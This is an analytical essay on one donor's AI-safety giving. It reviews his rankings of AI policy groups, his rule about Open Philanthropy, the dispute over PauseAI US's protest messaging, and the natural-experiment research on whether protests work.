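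Dickens asked why he should trust what he couldn't see. He also said that he objected on principle to hiding one's beliefs, and that groups make their goals harder to achieve by obscuring them. As evidence that openness works, he cited the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. David Manheim replied that the letter was indirect too, since a six-month pause wouldn't fix the problem. Dickens admitted that he had misremembered the letter as mentioning extinction, and said the Center for AI Safety's statement would have been a better example.

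Two of Dickens's top five, MIRI and the AI Safety and Governance Fund, help to test the assumption. Dickens had underrated MIRI because he judged it by its public work, and it had been meeting policymakers without publicizing it. This shows that hidden work exists, but not that it is good. Samin had shared the fund's plans with Dickens in confidence, and Dickens counted them in its favor. Some of the groups at the bottom might also have persuaded him with private work if he had asked.

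Inferring the quality of a group's private work from its public work is most reliable when both need the same knowledge. If a group's reports show that it doesn't understand extinction risk, it is unlikely to explain the risk well in a meeting. The inference is weaker when a group keeps its public work bland on purpose. It may be enough for a donor choosing among 28 groups to look elsewhere, but it isn't enough to conclude that a group does harm.

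Dickens checked six of Horizon's works and thought none was clearly useful for reducing existential risk. He was 55% confident that the world would be better off without Horizon. One commenter, shepardriley, found this harsh because many of the people now making decisions in Washington are bad at it. Samin had given Horizon $2,500 that year, hoping some of its fellows would do a lot of good, though he wished they knew more about extinction risk.

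### The rule about Open Philanthropy

As a rule of thumb, Dickens didn't want to fund anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. He was 80% confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy. He thought it preferred groups that looked respectable and played down extinction, and avoided groups that worked against AI companies. He also noted that some of its employees stood to make money if those companies did well.

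Neel Nanda called this position bizarre. He argued that even if Open Philanthropy had poor judgment, that would be a reason to ignore its approval, not to reject a group. He would have been more sympathetic to the argument that Open Philanthropy's grants make a group less neglected.

Dickens replied that he wanted to fund groups that put existential risk first and were willing to oppose AI companies. Open Philanthropy seemed to him unwilling to fund groups with either trait, so he considered a grant from it weak to moderate evidence that a group had neither. He said this hadn't affected his decisions because he had looked at what the groups did. Nanda still had doubts about the premises but agreed that the position was reasonable if they were true.

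Two days after the post appeared, Alex Lawsen announced that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, which he had investigated. Under the original rule, Palisade should have dropped out of the top five, but Dickens kept it there, which fits his milder version of the rule. The grant also counts against Dickens's view of Open Philanthropy, because Palisade was one of the few groups he thought focused on x-risk.

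His rankings follow the rule fairly closely. He mentioned Open Philanthropy's money in six reviews, and none of those groups reached the top five or the tier he would fund if he had more money. He put CSET, which had received $105 million, and Horizon in the bottom tier. He placed GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Centre for Long-Term Policy one tier above, and rated the Center for AI Safety good but well funded. This could mean that the rule influenced him more than he realized, or that he and Open Philanthropy like different kinds of work.

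### What happened to his favorites?

Dickens reviewed his leading candidates again in November 2025 and put in far more effort. A year later, in a post on Philosophical Multicore, he recalled spending 200 hours on that decision. The 2025 review doesn't mention the Center for AI Policy, which had closed earlier that year.

When the Center for AI Policy was founded, it said many organizations were building influence to use later, while it would write laws and lobby for them immediately. In February 2025, it brought AI researchers to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the technology's dangers, according to its *Leading Research Institutions Showcase Real-Time AI Threats*. But its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, later warned that traditional donors had turned it down and that it would have to shut within 30 days without new money.

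Kraus announced in the group's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the group was closing for lack of funding, with only a slim chance that new donations would revive it. By then the group had updated its model law to include independent checks on AI systems, security requirements for hardware and a dedicated federal oversight body. Kraus also listed eight bills that the group had endorsed and Congress had not passed, including one to protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

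Dickens was right that the group would struggle to raise money. He gave it none himself, though on Manifund he praised its concrete plan and urged foundations to support it. His whole $40,000 would have covered about nine days of its $1.6 million target budget for 2025, so only a much larger funder could have saved it. The closure doesn't show whether its lobbying was working.

The AI Safety and Governance Fund kept operating but lost its first-place ranking. In December 2024, Samin reported that two SFF evaluators had liked the project, while a third worried that it would swamp the effective altruism community with newcomers unfamiliar with its ideas. By November 2025, the fund had tested messages and built a chatbot that discusses extinction risk, which it used for further tests. Dickens had given it $10,000, twice what he had planned in the 2024 post. He gave no more because he was now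 less sure about the new project and about how far message testing could grow. He didn't report which messages had worked, although he had ranked the fund first mainly because it would find that out.

Dickens's opinion of Palisade had hardly changed, and it remained one of his favorites. It didn't answer his emails about its finances, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had funded it and was matching up to $900,000 in donations, which he took as a sign that it could use more money. Jens Aslaug, a reader who had donated almost $30,000 over the previous year, said Dickens's posts had inspired much of that giving. About 70% of the money had gone to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade.

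Dickens's opinion of MIRI improved. It had published a book on the danger of misaligned AI, one of the projects he had doubted in 2024, and the launch went better than he expected, with some surprising endorsements. He didn't yet know whether it would have a lasting effect. MIRI planned to expand its communications and its research on how to implement a global ban on superintelligence. Dickens usually preferred advocacy to research, but he liked that MIRI started by asking which policies would prevent extinction, while most research groups asked what they could publish. He also gave it credit for stability, since it had been his second choice in 2015 and a finalist in 2024.

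ControlAI gained the most from a change in its own work. It had won support from British politicians for its statement on AI risk and expanded into the United States, which removed Dickens's main reason for leaving it out. He tentatively called it his favorite among groups whose donations aren't tax-deductible, because it was the most open about its work and the most focused on extinction. He also became less worried about Existential Risk Observatory's Dutch base because he decided he had given too little weight to its articles in international media.

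## Why did most of the money go to a protest group?

Dickens planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to PauseAI Global, which supports volunteers who run protests, and $5,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund. He agreed with the usual advice that a small donor should give everything to one favorite charity, and he had always done so before. In 2024 that would have been the fund, but it was tiny, and he didn't want to supply too much of its budget.

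Dickens had sent the $5,000 to PauseAI Global before he thought of writing a review. He didn't know then that PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had split into separate organizations, and he said he would have chosen PauseAI US if he had known. He hadn't yet sent the other $35,000, and he invited readers to change his mind.

Dickens doesn't explain in either of his annual posts why he eventually gave the fund $10,000. One possible reason is in the comments, where Samin, who runs the fund, pointed out that SFF had given it only a preliminary grant, which made an extra donation more valuable. In December 2024, Samin added that SFF's main round had apparently allocated the fund less than it already had. Dickens had said from the start that SFF might not give more, so this news may have persuaded him, but that is a guess.

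### The case for PauseAI US

Dickens used to think that people protest mainly because it is fun and makes them feel useful. PauseAI's own writing about when protests work made him less skeptical, but he still distrusted the research on protests because sociology results often fail to replicate. He relied more on how neglected public advocacy is. Almost none of the money spent on AI goes to safety, he wrote, and almost none of the safety money goes to public advocacy. Polls already showed support for slowing AI, so PauseAI's job was to turn that support into policy.

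Dickens also thought individual donors had a special role because institutions avoid funding protests. Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, had written in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that influential effective altruists were denying her grant applications because protests weren't to their taste. She had been a leader in that community for a decade, but in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she wrote that she no longer considered herself a member. Elmore is not a neutral judge of why funders rejected her, but Dickens reported in 2025 that no grantmaker supported PauseAI US.

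Greg Colbourn, who had recently donated to both PauseAI groups, commented that the planned $30,000 would bring PauseAI US to five-sixths of its fundraising target. The gift could therefore make a visible difference. It would also make Dickens a major funder of PauseAI US, a role he had wanted to avoid with Samin's fund.

PauseAI US had a small paid staff, organized volunteers to write to Congress, and had one lobbyist, Felix De Simone. PauseAI Global had no full-time employees. Dickens said he couldn't tell who would be good at lobbying and could only look for reasons to expect someone to be bad. He found none except that De Simone was fairly junior. PauseAI US did well on meetings with congressional offices per person per month, though that measures effort more than persuasion.

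Dickens did not expect the protests to succeed. When Scott Alexander worried about losing the AI companies' goodwill, Dickens replied that he was picking "whichever bad plan seems the least bad". He later explained that most of the protests' value came from a small chance that they would grow a lot, perhaps after a frightening AI incident. This is a coherent reason to fund a small group, but it is hard to test because years without results would barely count against it.

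### Why not Stop AI?

Stop AI also protests against superintelligent AI, but its members have blocked traffic and the entrances to OpenAI's offices. PauseAI forbids its volunteers to do anything illegal or disruptive. Dickens thought Stop AI's tactics might be especially effective but might just as easily turn the public against the cause, and he wanted some evidence before funding them. He also thought its demand for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence went too far.

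An interview with the founders further lowered Dickens's opinion of the group. They said they had blocked OpenAI's entrance to make it harder for employees to build dangerous AI. When the interviewer asked why they had also blocked traffic, which affects bystanders, they said it was to raise awareness. Dickens noticed that they changed their rationale like this several times, and concluded that they had no clear idea of how their actions would achieve their goal.

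Colbourn replied that Stop AI had listened to criticism of the traffic blockades and was now focusing on OpenAI's gates. The group hoped to argue in court that breaking the law was necessary to prevent a much greater harm, and Colbourn thought winning such a case would be huge. By 2025 Dickens considered nonviolent blockades of AI companies morally justified, but he still saw little sign that they worked. On 21 November 2025, the day before Dickens published his new recommendations, Stop AI's co-founder Sam Kirchner missed a court hearing and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, according to Techdirt.

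### The Pentagon protest

Samin told Dickens that donations to PauseAI US would do net harm. His main example was a protest that Elmore organized at OpenAI on 12 February 2024. The announcement said that OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy and then taken on the Pentagon as a client. It demanded that OpenAI end the relationship.

Samin (2024) alleged in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* that this was deceptive because it didn't describe the work. OpenAI was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with open-source cybersecurity tools, and was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. Samin also argued that the policy covered only OpenAI's public service and had never prevented a separate deal with the military. He said he had warned Elmore about the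 wording on 31 January, and that three protesters were surprised when he told them the details afterward.

Elmore denied the charge of deception. She said she had mistakenly called the usage policy OpenAI's "charter", its guiding document, which made the change sound much worse than it was. She had spent hours correcting the error and had told the protesters about it before the event. Samin replied that he accepted the charter error as an honest mistake but objected to the missing context.

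Elmore also said in the comments on Samin's post that she hadn't expected people to assume the work involved weapons, and that she felt "chagrined at having miscommunicated". Looking back, she would have removed the language implying that OpenAI was a hypocrite. She said she had found Samin's criticisms too confusing to act on. She still thought the protest's target was fair, because cybersecurity work could be a first step toward closer military ties. Another crowd later gathered at OpenAI's headquarters over military AI, as Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes, but the 2024 announcement was still misleading.

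Samin also accused Elmore of threatening him to stop him from publishing, and of lying about their conversations. Elmore said she had suggested changes to his draft and told him he could post it.

Other readers took the wording more seriously than Elmore did, but few went as far as Samin. Jason found the announcement significantly misleading but gave no opinion on Elmore's intentions. He warned that when both sides of a dispute seem to be spinning the facts, people tend to do nothing, which helps the more powerful side. Oliver Habryka had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one because its message seemed deceptive, though not "super egregious". Another commenter, JWS, called the affair a "massive storm in a teacup".

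Dickens had read the exchange a few weeks before Samin raised it with him. He agreed that the message was misleading and said that intentional deception would be close to a dealbreaker, but he didn't think Elmore had intended it. He had needed two readings to understand Samin's objection himself, so he wasn't surprised that she had misunderstood it. The episode slightly lowered his opinion of both of them, and he said a pattern would worry him more. He thought PauseAI US was less competent than an ideal protest group but better than most that could exist. It troubled him that he still lacked "great clarity" about what the episode implied.

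That seems a fair reading of the evidence on intent, since Elmore's admissions look more like carelessness than a plan. But carelessness matters in a group that mainly produces public messages. Samin's other example was a claim on PauseAI's website that criminals would more likely than not use AI to shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. The leaders of PauseAI Global edited the claim after he spoke to them, so he urged Dickens to choose PauseAI Global if he had to fund either group, but Dickens kept to his plan. Samin had also wanted the effective altruism community to oversee PauseAI US. Elmore refused any such oversight, though she did intend to have her first employee check all communications.

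Colbourn defended the group on different grounds, arguing that if AI is likely to kill everyone soon, doing nothing is so dangerous that a protest group would have to behave very badly to make things worse. He also thought effective altruists were too quick to criticize the few people who were acting. Samin replied that he wanted people to act honestly, not to do nothing, and that manipulation tends to backfire. Colbourn's argument addresses only whether the group does harm, and a donor choosing among 28 organizations needs a much stronger reason to fund it.

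### Do protests work?

Dickens looked carefully at the research on protests only after his first donations. His April 2025 review, *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025), covered the best studies he could find. In it, he disclosed that, as a donor to PauseAI US, he would prefer to find that protests work. He excluded laboratory experiments because they may not reflect real behavior. He also excluded studies that only compare places with and without protests, because existing support for a cause can lead to protests.

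That left five natural experiments, most of which used rain. Unexpected rain on the day of a nationwide protest makes the crowds smaller in some counties, more or less at random. If the dry counties later vote differently, the protest is a likely cause. Dickens rescaled the Women's March and Earth Day results to make them comparable with the others.

| Protest | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
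| --- | --- | --- |
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.55 points | Nearby counties share the same weather |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' vote share up 2.48 points | Rain alone didn't predict attendance, so the study used a more complicated mix of weather measures |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for more environmental spending up 0.9 points | The result could be due to chance |
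| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Rain before the protests seemed to have similar effects |
| Violent protests, 1960s | Democratic vote share among white voters down 5.56 points | The rain analysis covers only violent protests |

Rain on other days shouldn't predict the same outcome, so checking whether it does is a good test. Madestam and colleagues ran this test for the Tea Party in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), and no date from 1980 to 2008 showed a cumulative effect as large as the protest day's. The Earth Day study also passed. It found that rain on that day predicted more birth defects about a decade later, possibly because smaller demonstrations led to weaker pollution control. The Black Lives Matter study failed the test because six of nine irrelevant periods gave statistically significant results, so Dickens left it out of his main calculations.

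He then combined the Tea Party and Women's March results. On average, if an extra 1% of the population protested, the favored side's vote share rose by about 12 percentage points. With only two studies, he couldn't tell whether researchers had failed to publish disappointing results, so he added two imaginary studies that found no effect to see how much this might matter. The estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

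Dickens was 90% confident that protests work in some contexts, but only about 75% confident in his calculations. Weaker evidence accounted for the difference. The studies are good evidence that large peaceful protests sometimes achieve something, but they don't support a precise estimate of the effect nearly as well.

### From nationwide marches to small ones

Every protest in the review was large, nationwide and American, and had goals that many people already shared. A reader asked whether this meant there was strong evidence that very large protests help but very little that small ones do. Dickens agreed, though he still expected small protests to help if large ones do.

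The figures give little reason to expect much from a small protest. By Dickens's estimate, each protester changed 3 to 12 votes. Even if small crowds were just as effective per person, a protest of 50 people would change only 150 to 600 votes, and a demand to pause AI doesn't indicate which party to vote for. The studies also looked at movements that had already become huge, so they can't show how often small groups grow that large. That chance of growth was the main reason Dickens gave for funding PauseAI.

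Elmore told Dickens that she wouldn't have given the studies' results much weight, whatever they were. She uses protests partly to show commitment and build a movement, and she thought the studies measured success too narrowly. She may be right, but discounting the studies means her strategy rests mostly on her own judgment.

Evidence from other countries is another reason for caution. *Protest and Incumbent Support* (Yeandle and Doyle, 2025) studied an anti-government demonstration in Ghana that took place during a survey. People interviewed just after the demonstration trusted and approved of the president more than those interviewed before it.

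Dickens later wrote a separate post on disruptive and violent protests. The evidence on disruption was mixed, so he felt he had been right to be uncertain about Stop AI. The 1960s result suggests that violence hurts a movement's cause, and peaceful groups may suffer for violence they had no part in. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI and Stop AI both faced questions after someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

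### Another $40,000

In November 2025 Dickens announced that he would give PauseAI US $40,000, this time without splitting the money. The protests had produced no big visible effect in the past year, which he had expected but still counted as weak evidence against them. He still preferred political advocacy in the abstract, but most information about whether lobbying works comes from the lobbyists, and he didn't trust them to judge their own work.

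In 2024, Dickens had overlooked the group's letter-writing. In May 2025, PauseAI US organized a campaign asking members of Congress not to impose a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and by November it was running another in support of the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Dickens had estimated the cost-effectiveness of such campaigns and concluded that they looked valuable. He knew of no other group running them on specific AI safety bills; MIRI and ControlAI offered only general pages for contacting representatives. He thought the letters might be the most important thing PauseAI US did.

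The argument for letter-writing is better than the one for protests, because a letter about a particular bill has a clear target and a deadline. But Dickens made his first large gift to the group because of its protests, and found this better argument later.

Tax rules also narrowed the choice. Most of Dickens's charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, an account that can give to charities but not political groups, so it could fund PauseAI US but not ControlAI. He said he might make a separate political donation before the end of the year. The options included the congressional campaigns of Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who had sponsored state AI safety laws, though he thought those laws were far too weak to prevent extinction.

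Dickens's example didn't necessarily lead other donors to fund protests. Jens Aslaug, whose policy donations went mainly to Palisade, wasn't sure where the money would have gone without Dickens's posts.

PauseAI's later record consists mostly of activities. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, praises advocacy meetings in which technical and policy specialists worked together. It also describes a well-organized protest that strengthened the group's solidarity but attracted little outside attention. At least part of the movement was still short of money. A commenter on the fundraising post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked how PauseAI, apparently meaning the global group, was telling its volunteers that it had funds only until October.
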